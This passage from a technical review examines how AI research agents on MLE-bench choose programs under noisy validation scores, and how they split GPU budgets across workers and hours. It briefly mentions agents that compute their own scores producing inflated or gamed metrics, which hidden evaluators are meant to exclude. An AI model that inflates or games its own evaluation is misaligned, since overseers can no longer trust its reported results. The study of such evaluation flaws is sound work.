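No real selection rule could capture all of it, however, because test scores are noisy too. If the test set in the earlier example of 100 equally good programs also has 1,000 examples, the oracle picks the program with the highest test score, which averages 92.4%, while an agent that selects by validation score gets 90%. The oracle appears to gain 2.4 points even though there is no better program to find. When the oracle guides the whole search, it can also build on programs that were lucky on the test data. The 9.4 to 16.6 points are therefore an upper limit on the benefit of perfectly reliable scores.

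A simpler remedy is to submit several programs. Toledo and colleagues took the *k* programs with the highest validation scores and counted the best test result among them. With *k* = 3, performance rose by about 10%. Choosing *k* programs at random from the tree worked less well, so a high validation score is informative even though the top program is often not the best. Part of the gain is also luck, because the best of three equally good programs scores about 0.8 points above their true accuracy when their errors on 1,000 test examples are independent. An agent that may submit only once can't do this, but it could use some of its remaining time to test the top three on fresh data.

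### Longer searches

Selection bias grows with the number of programs, so the gap should widen as a search continues. Toledo and colleagues compared AIDE's actual medal rate with the rate it would have had if its validation scores had been test scores. Over 24 hours, the validation-based rate kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

Three agents were also run for 90 hours, with ten runs per task. AIDE stopped improving. Monte Carlo search with the new operators improved until about 50 hours, then got worse. Greedy search with the same operators peaked at about 53%, six points above the best 24-hour result, then also declined. Validation scores kept rising throughout. By the end, the gap between validation and test scores was about as large for the agents with new operators as for AIDE.

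Differences between runs also make such comparisons uncertain. Using their 20 runs per task, Toledo and colleagues showed that the ranking of agents could easily have changed with only a few runs. They recommend at least 10 runs per task and preferably 20. Ten runs on each of the 22 Lite tasks take about as much compute as three on each of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, and Toledo and colleagues consider the Lite runs more reliable for comparing agents.

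### Hidden consistent evaluation

In AIRA₂, Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to stop this decline with hidden consistent evaluation, a protocol that uses the hidden labels and separate scoring software described earlier. It uses the same random 80/10/10 split of the labelled data for every program and run. One hidden 10% guides the search, and the other is used only to choose the final program.

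A drawback of the protocol is that AIRA₂ submits its chosen model without retraining it on the 20% it held back. To measure the protocol's benefit, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran a version in which programs chose their own splits and reported their own scores, as in AIDE. Both versions ran on MLE-bench-30 with Gemini 3 Pro and eight GPUs.

| Time | Percentile rank with the protocol | Percentile rank without it | Difference |
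|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours, which don't match its table. The gains are large in both sets of figures, relative to standard errors of about four points.

Without the protocol, two more days of searching brought no improvement. The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is much too small to count as a decline, unlike the deterioration that Toledo and colleagues saw. With the protocol, an oracle that picked the final program by test score would have added about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

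At 24 hours, the version without the protocol won any medal in 46.5% of runs, compared with 57.8% for the full version, but it won gold almost as often (30.7% against 32.2%). If noise mostly made the agent submit its second- or third-best program, gold medals should have fallen the most, because they leave the least room for error. The pattern is consistent with a smaller number of runs going badly wrong, as could happen when a bug produces a false score. This is weak evidence, because the medal rates have standard errors of about five percentage points.

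### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, not memorisation of the data, caused the decline in earlier agents. Their main evidence is a comparison between choosing AIRA₂'s final program using the 10% of the data used for search and choosing it using an untouched 10%. If AIRA₂ had adapted its programs to the search data, choosing with the untouched data should have produced clearly better test results, but the difference was marginal. Test results also kept improving over 72 hours when the choice was based on the search data.

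This is good evidence that AIRA₂ did little memorising, but weaker evidence about earlier agents, because the protocol removes some of the opportunities to memorise. AIDE's programs have access to all the labels they are validated on, while AIRA₂'s agent receives only one score per program. At 1 to 20 programs per GPU per day on compute-heavy tasks, eight GPUs would produce between 24 and 480 scores in 72 hours.

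The protocol also changes three things at once, and the ablation removes all of them together:

| | Without the protocol | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Splits | Each program can choose its own | Fixed for all programs |
| Validation labels | Visible to the agent | Hidden |
| Evaluator | The program's own code | Separate software |

Fixed splits, hidden labels, and separate software could each explain much of the gain. Fixed splits make comparisons more reliable, as in the rise from 65% to 79% in the earlier example. Hidden labels prevent a program from training on its validation data. Separate software keeps bugs and gamed metrics out of the tree. Hambardzumyan and colleagues count false scores from bugs as part of the noise, but repeated measurement would not correct a bug, although it would average out the luck of a split.

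The protocol improved results even though its scores probably had more sampling error than those from five-fold cross-validation. It scores each program on only 10% of the labelled data, while cross-validation uses all of it, so larger validation samples can't explain the improvement. On the MLE-bench version of the cactus task, which has about 14,200 labelled photographs, a program with 98% accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points under the protocol and about 0.12 under cross-validation.

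Separating the other explanations would require tests that change one factor at a time. For example, an agent could receive a fixed split with visible labels and still score itself, or separate software could score programs on a new hidden split each time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't report such tests. They expect that real overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

### Consistency without hidden labels

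A later experiment comes closer to testing consistency alone. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several ways to organise a coding agent's work on 29 MLE-bench tasks. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU, and most of the experiments used the language model GLM 5.2. The agents wrote their own validation code, so they could see the labels and computed their own scores.

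When the agent made separate attempts from scratch and submitted the one with the best validation score, it finished 6.8 percentile points below an oracle's choice. That gap is larger than the biggest difference Brilliantov and colleagues found between search policies, which was 2.7 points. The gap was only 1.9 points for Malena, their simplest agent, which works in one continuous session for the full 24 hours. They suggest that Malena's scores are more comparable because it reuses the same validation code across attempts.

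If they are right, an agent can avoid most of the loss without hidden labels or a separate evaluator. This supports the view of Hambardzumyan and colleagues that inconsistent evaluation caused much of the loss in earlier agents. But GLM 5.2 is also newer and may make fewer mistakes in its validation code. The gap also depends on the number and variety of submissions, since an oracle gains more from many unrelated programs than from a few similar ones.

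The same problem appears on a larger scale when several sessions run at once. In a test on 14 tasks, Brilliantov and colleagues ran three Malena sessions in parallel on the same machine. In one version, the sessions could message each other.

| Set-up | Percentile rank, chosen by validation score | Percentile rank, chosen by oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three separate sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
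| Three sessions with messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three separate sessions found better programs than one session did, but about half of the advantage disappeared when the agents had to choose by validation score. Each session may measure accuracy differently, so the highest score can come from the validation code that overestimates accuracy the most. The gap grew much wider when sessions could exchange messages, and the experiment doesn't show why. A session with an inflated score may have persuaded the others to copy its approach.

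## Experiments per day and how to divide a compute budget

A search can choose only among the programs it has had time to run. On one GPU, an agent that waits for each experiment before it writes the next program gets through

$$n=\frac{T}{t_{\text{write}}+t_{\text{run}}+t_{\text{score}}}$$

programs. *T* is the length of the search, and the other terms are the average times to write a program, train its model and score the result. If writing and scoring take two minutes together, a 24-hour search produces these totals:

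| Length of each training run | Programs finished in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 120 |
| 1 hour | 23 |
| 4 hours | 5 |
| 9 hours | 2 |

The last three rows roughly cover the 1 to 20 programs a day that Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate for compute-heavy tasks. At four hours per run, AIDE would spend the whole day on its five initial drafts and have no time left to improve them.

Lighter tasks allow far more experiments per day. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE on all 75 MLE-bench tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted about 294 model calls per competition. If AIDE needs two calls per program, one to write it and one to read its output, it ran about 150 programs per competition, or one every ten minutes.

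### Hours, GPU-hours and hardware

A 24-hour limit restricts elapsed (wall-clock) time but not GPU-hours, which are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each one is in use. Eight GPUs running for three hours use as many GPU-hours as one GPU running for 24 hours, but they finish 21 hours sooner.

The wall-clock limit can determine which agent looks best. Toledo and colleagues compared search policies over 24 hours. Greedy and Monte Carlo search differed noticeably after three hours, all the agents performed about equally at ten, and clear differences appeared only after 19. Several MLE-bench leaderboard entries stop at 12 hours.

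The amount of computing in a GPU-hour also depends on the hardware. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of leaderboard set-ups, one agent had an old V100 for 12 hours, another had two consumer-grade 4090s for 24 hours, and a third, Leeroo, had an H100. Leeroo stopped after 24 hours or $200 of spending, or as soon as MLE-bench's own grader awarded it a medal, a signal that no Kaggle entrant would have had.

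### How long one experiment may take

The time limit on a single program matters as much as the limit on the search. Under MLE-bench's original nine-hour cap, a single program that hangs can waste more than a third of the day. Toledo and colleagues lowered the cap to four hours, and performance did not drop, while the average tree contained more working programs.

A tight cap can still lead a search to discard good ideas. In a competition to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, AIRA₂ gave a successful network a second quantity to predict, and the validation score fell. The language model identified from the log that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the loss had not yet converged. It then trained a larger network for much longer. That program reached bronze-medal level, and later revisions reached gold. A greedy agent would probably have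 dropped the idea after the first bad score.

MARS, the agent by Chen and colleagues, uses a softer limit. It runs Monte Carlo tree search with a reward that falls as programs take longer:

$$R(v)=G(v)\left(\frac{t(v)}{L(v)}\right)^{w},\qquad w=-0.07$$

*G(v)* is the program's validation score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 as in the UCT formula for code, *t(v)* is its running time, and *L(v)* is its time limit. Halving the running time raises the reward by about 5%. Under a four-hour limit, a one-hour program with a rescaled score of 0.91 gets about the same reward as a four-hour program with a score of 1.

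With this penalty, 19.5% of the programs that MARS tried improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it is only moderate evidence that the penalty helps. A penalty about twice as strong did worse because the search favoured trivial programs that ran quickly. Testing each program on a shorter run or less data can also save time.

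### The cost of the language model

Model providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, so Toledo and colleagues ran fewer searches in parallel with OpenAI's o3. They hosted DeepSeek R1 on their own servers partly to avoid these limits.

The price also varies widely between agents. Chen and colleagues measured it for three agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and one GPU. Toledo and colleagues developed the AIRA-dojo software.

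| Agent | Hours | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price of model calls | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 24 | 294 | 3.5 million | 0.63 million | $10.60 | 23.1% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24 | 867 | 12.8 million | 2.30 million | $39.00 | 24.4% |
| MARS | 4 | 122 | 4.4 million | 0.12 million | $9.60 | 28.4% |
| MARS | 24 | 595 | 28.7 million | 0.60 million | $60.50 | 43.1% |

MARS uses far more input tokens than output tokens because its prompts include lessons from earlier experiments. Google charges more per token for prompts above 200,000 tokens, which raises the cost of the 24-hour version.

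Whether these sums matter depends on what the GPU costs. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents turned a raw language model with 4 billion parameters into a general assistant, using 32 GPUs for 104 hours. The project cost about $11,800. The agents' own model calls made up 9% of that, which leaves roughly $3.20 per GPU-hour, or $77 a day for one GPU. At this rate, model calls would account for about 12% of the bill for a day of AIDE and 44% for a day of MARS. Four hours of MARS would cost about $22 in total and win slightly more medals than a day of AIDE, which would cost $88.

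### Where the time goes

With several agents at work, throughput also depends on how much they get in each other's way. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divides the time for one trial into four parts and gives the throughput of *N* agents as

$$T(N)=\frac{N\,\eta}{\tau},\qquad \tau=\tau_{\text{run}}+\tau_{\text{eval}}+\tau_{\text{queue}}+\tau_{\text{log}}$$

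η is the parallel efficiency, which equals 1 if *N* agents complete *N* times as many trials as one agent. In that study, ten agents completed 16.79 trials an hour, so each finished one about every 36 minutes. Efficiency was below 1 because the agents shared a pool of GPUs, a job queue and a log file that only one agent could write to at a time.

GPUs can sit idle even while agents are waiting to use them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes more than a thousand agent sessions running at once, reports an early period when agents had reserved every GPU and about five more calls were waiting for each one, but the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each reservation lasted for the whole remote call, including the 12 to 15 seconds it took to start a shell and the time spent compiling code on a CPU. Adding agents would probably have lengthened the queue without producing more experiments.

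The engineers moved compilation out of the reservation, cut the shell's start-up to milliseconds and made detailed performance measurements optional. The number of programs evaluated per hour rose by a factor of 3.6 on the same GPUs. They made all the changes in one restart, while other parts of the system were also improving, so the increase can't be credited to any single change.

In Athanor, the agents requested 255 full evaluations over 104 hours, or about 15 a day for each eight-GPU machine. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available GPU-hours, and the agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning. A job can hold a GPU without keeping it busy, as the CompoundingKernel case shows, but experiments clearly took up most of the time. Even so, Zhou and colleagues found the clearest limit was how few different ideas the agents tried. All four ran on the same language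 model and settled on one recipe early.

When experiments are short, writing the programs takes most of the time. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent working on optimisation problems where the language model took 3 to 13 minutes to write a candidate and the test took from a few seconds to about a minute. A second GPU would be nearly useless there, but making several model calls at once helps a great deal. On one task, writing new candidates while testing earlier ones increased the agent's throughput 2.4-fold.

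### Asynchronous search

Running several GPUs in parallel brings another kind of waiting. A generational evolutionary search writes a batch of programs, runs them all, and then chooses parents for the next batch. Every GPU has to wait for the slowest program in the batch. AIRA₂ avoids this with asynchronous steady-state search:

1. Give each GPU its own worker, a language-model agent that can run small experiments and fix errors before it submits a program.
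2. Start a program on every worker.
3. When any worker submits, score its program and add it to the population straight away.
4. Choose one parent, or two for crossover, from the programs scored so far, and send the worker a new assignment.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

Suppose four GPUs run programs that take 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours, and later programs repeat this pattern. The table shows which program each GPU runs in each of the first six hours.

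| Method | GPU | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generational | A | 1 | idle | idle | idle | idle | idle |
| Generational | B | 2 | 2 | idle | idle | idle | idle |
| Generational | C | 3 | 3 | 3 | idle | idle | idle |
| Generational | D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asynchronous | A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Asynchronous | B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
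| Asynchronous | C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Asynchronous | D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After six hours, the generational search has finished four programs and the asynchronous search has finished eight. After 12 hours, the totals are eight and 16. If every program took equally long, the two methods would finish the same number.

A search that never waits chooses parents with less information. GPU A becomes free after one hour, when only program 1 has a score, so program 5 must descend from program 1 or start from scratch. Program 4 might be the best of the first four, but the search cannot build on it until hour 7. Programs that finish quickly can therefore have descendants earlier, regardless of their quality.

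A worker can also finish a revision after the search has moved on to better parents. *FlashEvolve* (2026) splits each step into stages, such as proposing and validating, with a queue between them. Each queued item carries the version number of the population it came from, so the software can recognise out-of-date work. Each stage has its own number of workers, so an operator can add capacity only where work piles up.

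AIRA₂ uses a simpler scheme that reserves one GPU for each worker. The GPU may sit idle while the language model generates text, but no worker has to wait for one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that eight GPUs give about eight times the throughput of one.

### One, four and eight GPUs

Increasing throughput eightfold improved performance by much less than a factor of eight. These are the average percentile ranks of AIRA₂ on MLE-bench-30 with Gemini 3 Pro.

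| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

At 24 hours, going from one GPU to four added 14.4 points, and going from four to eight added only 0.6. At 72 hours, four GPUs were slightly ahead of eight. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unclear whether the second four GPUs help on long runs. Switching to a better language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised the 24-hour result with eight GPUs from 71.8 to 81.5, a much larger gain than the second four GPUs gave.

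Several GPUs do better than one partly because they provide more computing, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared one GPU with eight after equal GPU-hours. Eight GPUs led by 3.1 points at 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144. The paper's text gives these times in hours, but the chart's caption gives them in GPU-hours. The caption must be right, because eight GPUs scored 59.9 after three hours (24 GPU-hours) and one GPU scored 56.8 after 24 hours, a difference of 3.1.

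This first result is surprising because a single GPU can build a longer chain of revisions. If every program took an hour, one GPU could build a chain of 24 revisions in 24 GPU-hours, each informed by all the earlier ones. Eight GPUs would also produce 24 programs in the same 24 GPU-hours, but no chain could be longer than three. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that the eight workers make up for the shorter chains because they start from a more diverse population and can try different revisions of the same parent at once. This helps only if the workers also build on one another's results, as the comparison of evolution with independent attempts showed.

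The two larger leads, at 96 and 144 GPU-hours, are doubtful. A single GPU would need four days to use 96 GPU-hours and six days to use 144, but the paper says every run lasted 72 hours. Averaging its task-by-task results for eight GPUs after 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours, gives 68.8. That is 5.3 points above the single GPU's score at 72 hours, which is almost exactly the reported lead. The comparison therefore seems to reuse the single GPU's 72-hour score at the larger budgets. If so, the lead grows partly because only the eight-GPU runs get more compute after 72 GPU-hours.

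Comparing four GPUs with eight is cleaner at 96 GPU-hours. The search scored 71.2 with four GPUs after 24 hours and 68.8 with eight after 12 hours. The difference is within the noise, but it gives no reason to prefer eight GPUs.

### A law for workers and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the percentile rank *P* of *N* workers after *t* hours:

$$P(N,t)=100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=\alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

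With no workers or no time, *g* is 0 and so is *P*. As either grows without limit, *P* approaches 100. Because of the logarithms, each extra worker or hour adds less than the one before. The constant α controls how fast *P* rises overall, γ controls how it responds to time, and β controls how it responds to the number of workers. Fitting the formula to runs with 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers gave α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854.

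The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but base 10 reproduces its results. For one worker after 24 hours, log(64.1) is 1.81 and log(5.85) is 0.77, so *g* = 1.35 and *P* is about 57. Natural logarithms would give a *P* of 88. The table compares observed and calculated values.

| GPUs | 3 hours, observed / law | 24 hours, observed / law | 72 hours, observed / law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 / 41.5 | 56.8 / 57.4 | 63.5 / 63.0 |
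| 4 | 56.9 / 54.7 | 71.2 / 69.7 | 76.5 / 74.4 |
| 8 | 59.9 / 59.6 | 71.8 / 73.8 | 76.0 / 78.0 |

The law fits closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, but its errors follow a pattern. Its predictions are 1.5 to 2.2 points too low for four GPUs and, on the longer runs, 2 points too high for eight. It therefore overstates the gain from going from four GPUs to eight.

The law also predicts that the single GPU would have gained only about one point by 96 hours and three by 144. If the equal-compute comparison did stop the single GPU at 72 hours, the corrected leads would be roughly 4 and 5 points instead of 5.2 and 7.5.

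### Splitting a fixed budget

With a budget of *C* GPU-hours, *N* workers can run for *t* = *C*/*N* hours each. The best split follows from the formula.

1. *P* rises whenever *g* rises, and α only multiplies *g*, so it is enough to maximise log(γ*C*/*N* + 1) · log(β*N* + 1).
2. Write *x* = β*N* and *y* = γ*C*/*N*. Their product, βγ*C*, is the same for every *N*.
3. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives

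$$\frac{1+x}{x}\log(1+x)=\frac{1+y}{y}\log(1+y)$$

4. Both sides are the same function, and that function always increases, so they can be equal only if *x* = *y*.
5. Therefore β*N* = γ*C*/*N*, and

$$N^*=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma C}{\beta}},\qquad t^*=\sqrt{\frac{\beta C}{\gamma}}$$

The best number of workers grows with the square root of the budget. If the budget quadruples, it is best to use twice as many workers and run each one twice as long.

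For 24 GPU-hours, the formula gives $N^*=\sqrt{2.631\times24/4.854}\approx3.6$, which rounds to four workers for six hours each.

| Workers | Hours each | Predicted percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 60.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 61.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 59.6 |
| 24 | 1 | 53.0 |

Using two to eight workers gives a score within 1.5 points of the best, so the exact number in that range hardly matters. A single worker scores almost four points below the best, and 24 workers score eight points below it because each has time to do very little.

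Changing the split can't make up for a small budget, and the gains from a larger budget soon become small. With eight GPUs for 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours, the law predicts a percentile rank of 78.0. The ideal split of the same budget, 18 workers for 32 hours, would reach only 78.5. Taken literally, the law implies that a rank of 90 would need about 95,000 GPU-hours per task.

### How far the law carries

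An extrapolation that long is unreliable, because the fit covers one agent on one benchmark with at most eight workers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues limit their preference for more workers to their asynchronous evolutionary design.

The ceiling of 100 is an assumption of the formula, and the law describes only an average over 30 very different tasks. With eight GPUs, AIRA₂ reached a percentile rank of 100 on a plant-disease task within three hours, so more compute could not improve its rank. On the taxi-fare task it scored 37.5 after three hours and 37.0 after 72, and on a task to detect toxic comments it stayed near 8 throughout. The average rises mainly because of tasks between these extremes, such as deriving a chemical formula from a picture of a molecule, where the rank went from 20 to 69. The average curve therefore can't show the best way to split a compute budget for a single task.

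The high $R^2$ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the points along each curve come from the same runs at successive times, and a smooth curve with three adjustable constants will fit such points well. The formula needs to be tested on runs it was not fitted to.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept β, assuming that it reflects how the workers cooperate rather than which model they use, and refitted the other constants to runs with one and two workers, which gave α = 2.673 and γ = 0.481. The typical error on the held-out eight-worker runs was 3.6 points. For eight workers, the formula predicts a score of 62 after three hours and 87 after 72 hours, while AIRA₂ scored 71.7 and 83.1. The formula doesn't capture the agent's fast start or how early it levels off.

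The new constants also lower $N^*$ for 24 GPU-hours to about 1.5, which rounds to two, so the advice becomes two workers for 12 hours. A team would have to repeat the calibration with its own model and tasks before committing a large budget.

### Longer sessions or more of them

Other agents face the same choice with tokens instead of GPU-hours. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the solutions of four agent systems improved on four benchmarks as their budget grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

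Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. If one group has ten times as many attempts as another and all are equally promising, the best attempt is ten times as likely to come from the larger group. Agents can gain faster at first because they learn from their earlier attempts, but their gains later slow, and beyond some point a longer session has no advantage over separate ones. The paper uses that point to choose the number and length of sessions. If that point were 10 million tokens, a budget of 100 million would cover ten sessions of that length.

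In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, improvement typically levelled off after about nine hours. The agents then spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of old experiments, which fits with a language model losing track of a growing history. AIRA₂ kept improving for 72 hours, perhaps because each assignment starts a new conversation that contains only the parent programs and some information about them.

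The workers need not all share one population either. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents into teams of different sizes, and an intermediate size did better than both 100 separate agents and a single team of 100. The first 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the eventual gain. Between 10 and 20 agents, each added agent raised the score by 1.27% when the agents worked in teams and by 0.64% when they worked alone.

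For tree search, the equivalent would be growing several trees in parallel. Chen and colleagues tried two at once and won medals in 62.7% of MLE-bench runs, compared with 56.0% for a single tree. But the two-tree version had two H100 GPUs and 48 processor cores, while the single tree had one older A100 and 12 cores, so the extra hardware may explain the whole difference.

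## Cheaper tests before a full run

An agent can score more programs in a day by using extra GPUs or, on a single GPU, by running quicker tests. It could train each program for 15 minutes instead of four hours, or on a tenth of the data, and give full runs only to the programs that do well. However, a quick test could rank programs in the wrong order. A test's fidelity is how closely its results match those of the full experiment.

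Even a tiny test predicts well whether a full run will crash. Running program 7 of the cactus trace for one minute on a hundred photographs would have exposed its mismatched array sizes. MARS, the agent by Chen and colleagues, writes its code in separate modules, such as data loading and training, and tests each one before running the whole program. It is much harder to tell from a small test which of two working programs is better.

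### How accurate a cheap test has to be

Suppose an agent has one GPU for 24 hours and a full run takes four. It can run six programs in full, or it can spend 20 hours on 80 tests of 15 minutes each and the last four hours on a full run of the winner. (This ignores the time needed to write the programs.) If the quality of the programs follows a bell curve and the cheap score has a correlation of ρ with the full result, the winner's expected quality is

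$$\rho\,m_N$$

standard deviations above average. Here $m_N$ is the expected highest value among *N* random draws, which is 1.27 for six programs and 2.43 for 80. The chance that the cheap test puts two random programs in the right order is

$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

| Correlation with the full result | Pairs in the right order | Expected quality of the best of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.7 |
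| 0.5 | 67% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.9 |

Six full runs would give 1.27 if their scores were exact, so in this example the preliminary test is the better choice if it gets more than about two-thirds of pairs right.

### Successive halving

An agent doesn't have to choose between one short test and a full run. Successive halving, a standard method for tuning the settings of machine learning models, lengthens the test as the field narrows. With 16 candidates and a full run of four hours, it works like this:

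1. Train all 16 for 15 minutes and score them.
2. Keep the best eight and train them until each has had 30 minutes.
3. Keep the best four and train them to one hour.
4. Keep the best two and train them to two hours.
5. Train the winner to the full four hours.

| Round | Candidates | Total training for each | GPU-hours added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 30 minutes | 2 |
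| 3 | 4 | 1 hour | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 hours | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 hours | 2 |

The total is 12 GPU-hours, 81% less than the 64 needed for 16 full runs. This assumes that each program can continue from where it stopped. If every round restarts training from scratch, each round takes four GPU-hours and the total is 20, which is still 69% less than 64.

Starting the full run again from scratch can make the short test fairer. Many programs lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) towards the end of training, and their scores often improve sharply at that point. A 15-minute test includes this stage if it uses a program designed to finish in 15 minutes, rather than a four-hour program stopped early.

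Successive halving also needs a batch of candidates at the start, whereas AIDE writes one program at a time and bases each on earlier results. An agent could apply successive halving to 16 first drafts or 16 revisions of one parent.

### Learning curves that cross

A short run favours programs that learn quickly, which may not be the ones that perform best after a full run. For example, a small network might start well and soon level off, while a large one starts badly but keeps improving.

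| Training time | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 30 minutes | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| 2 hours | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| 4 hours | 95.9% | 97.5% |

The curves cross after about 53 minutes, so any shorter test ranks the two networks in the wrong order. More validation data wouldn't help, because the 15-minute scores are accurate measurements of networks that have trained for 15 minutes. Successive halving would drop the large network in the first round if eight of the other candidates scored above 90%. Testing on a small sample of the data can cause the same mistake, since large networks often need more examples to overtake small ones.

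Nobody knows in advance when the curves will cross. Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times, with a different first test each time. Some rounds start with many candidates and short runs, and others start with a few candidates and long runs. For a four-hour full run, the standard version of Hyperband would use these five starting points:

| First test | Candidates | GPU-hours, restarting each round |
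|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 18 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 17 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 18 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 20 |

If the large network is among the seven candidates that start with an hour, it beats the small one at the first comparison. This protection reduces the saving. Hyperband uses 93 GPU-hours for 43 candidates, 46% less than full runs would take. An agent with one GPU for 24 hours would have time for only one of the five starting points.

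### A good branch with a bad score

A program can also look bad because it trained too briefly, as in AIRA₂'s 15-minute run in the competition on magnetic interactions between atoms. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the agent had just raised its score by training eight separate networks, one for each type of interaction. It then had the networks also predict Mulliken charges, estimates of how electric charge is distributed among a molecule's atoms. This auxiliary task was meant to teach the networks something useful about molecules, but the score fell.

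AIRA₂'s rank-based rule can choose a program that isn't the best, and it picked the weaker program as the next parent. The language model concluded from the short running time and still-falling loss that the networks had underfitted, meaning they had not yet learned all they could from the data. A larger model, trained for longer, then reached bronze-medal level. Combining it with the data preparation from a much weaker program raised the result to silver and later to gold.

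The agent learned more from the learning curve and the running time together than from the score. But the successful revision changed both the size of the model and the length of training, so a larger model might have done as well without the charges. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this case as an example of good behaviour, so we can't tell from it how often such diagnoses are right.

AIRA₂'s workers can run small experiments before they submit a program. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the workers with single calls to the language model, the average percentile rank was 5.5 points lower after three hours, but only 2.3 points lower after 72 hours. This is consistent with small experiments mainly saving time. But the workers can also debug their code interactively, which may explain some of the difference, and the standard errors of about 3.5 points are larger than the later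 differences.

### The fixed 25-minute run

Si and colleagues built a short test into their pre-training task. The task comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as little time as possible. Searching on that measure directly would be awkward because a slow program could run for hours before it reached the target. They instead gave every program 25 minutes and scored it by the reciprocal of its final loss:

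$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\text{validation loss}}$$

The score is the reciprocal of the loss, so higher is better and the programs' ranking is unchanged. The starting code had a loss of 3.255, which gives a score of 0.307. The best program, from a search with Claude 4.5 Opus, had a loss of 3.141 and a score of 0.318.

A fixed time limit rewards efficient code as well as good ideas, because a program that runs each training step faster can fit in more steps. But the search ranks programs by their loss at the time limit, while the contest ranks them by how quickly they reach a loss of 3.28. Suppose one program reaches 3.28 after 15 minutes and levels off at 3.20, while another takes 20 minutes to reach 3.28 but gets down to 3.15 by the time limit. The first would win the contest, but the search would rank the second higher. The search would also reject a change that starts to help only after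 30 minutes, or only in a larger model.

Si and colleagues checked their top program on the contest's own measure, the time taken to reach 3.28. The program took 19.7 minutes and the starting code took 35.9, so the gain carried over. The conditions must have differed in some way, since the starting code had already gone below 3.28 in the 25-minute runs. The researchers timed only the top program, so another program from the search might have been faster. The best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

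### Weighing gain against running time

In principle, an agent should choose the experiment with the largest expected gain per hour. If it has plenty of ideas that take one hour to test, a one-hour run with an expected gain of 0.2 points is a better use of time than a four-hour run with an expected gain of 0.6.

MARS uses a time-penalised reward in the UCT formula in place of the plain score. The reward is the rescaled validation score multiplied by $(t/L)^w$, where *t*/*L* is the share of the time limit that a program used. MARS tries to improve each working program at most twice. If the best score hasn't risen for a set number of programs, the search can return to the root and write a new draft.

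The formula only directs later attempts towards branches that have scored well and run quickly. It doesn't estimate the gain from a future experiment or cut any run short. The penalty also doesn't affect which program MARS submits, because MARS chooses that by validation score alone.

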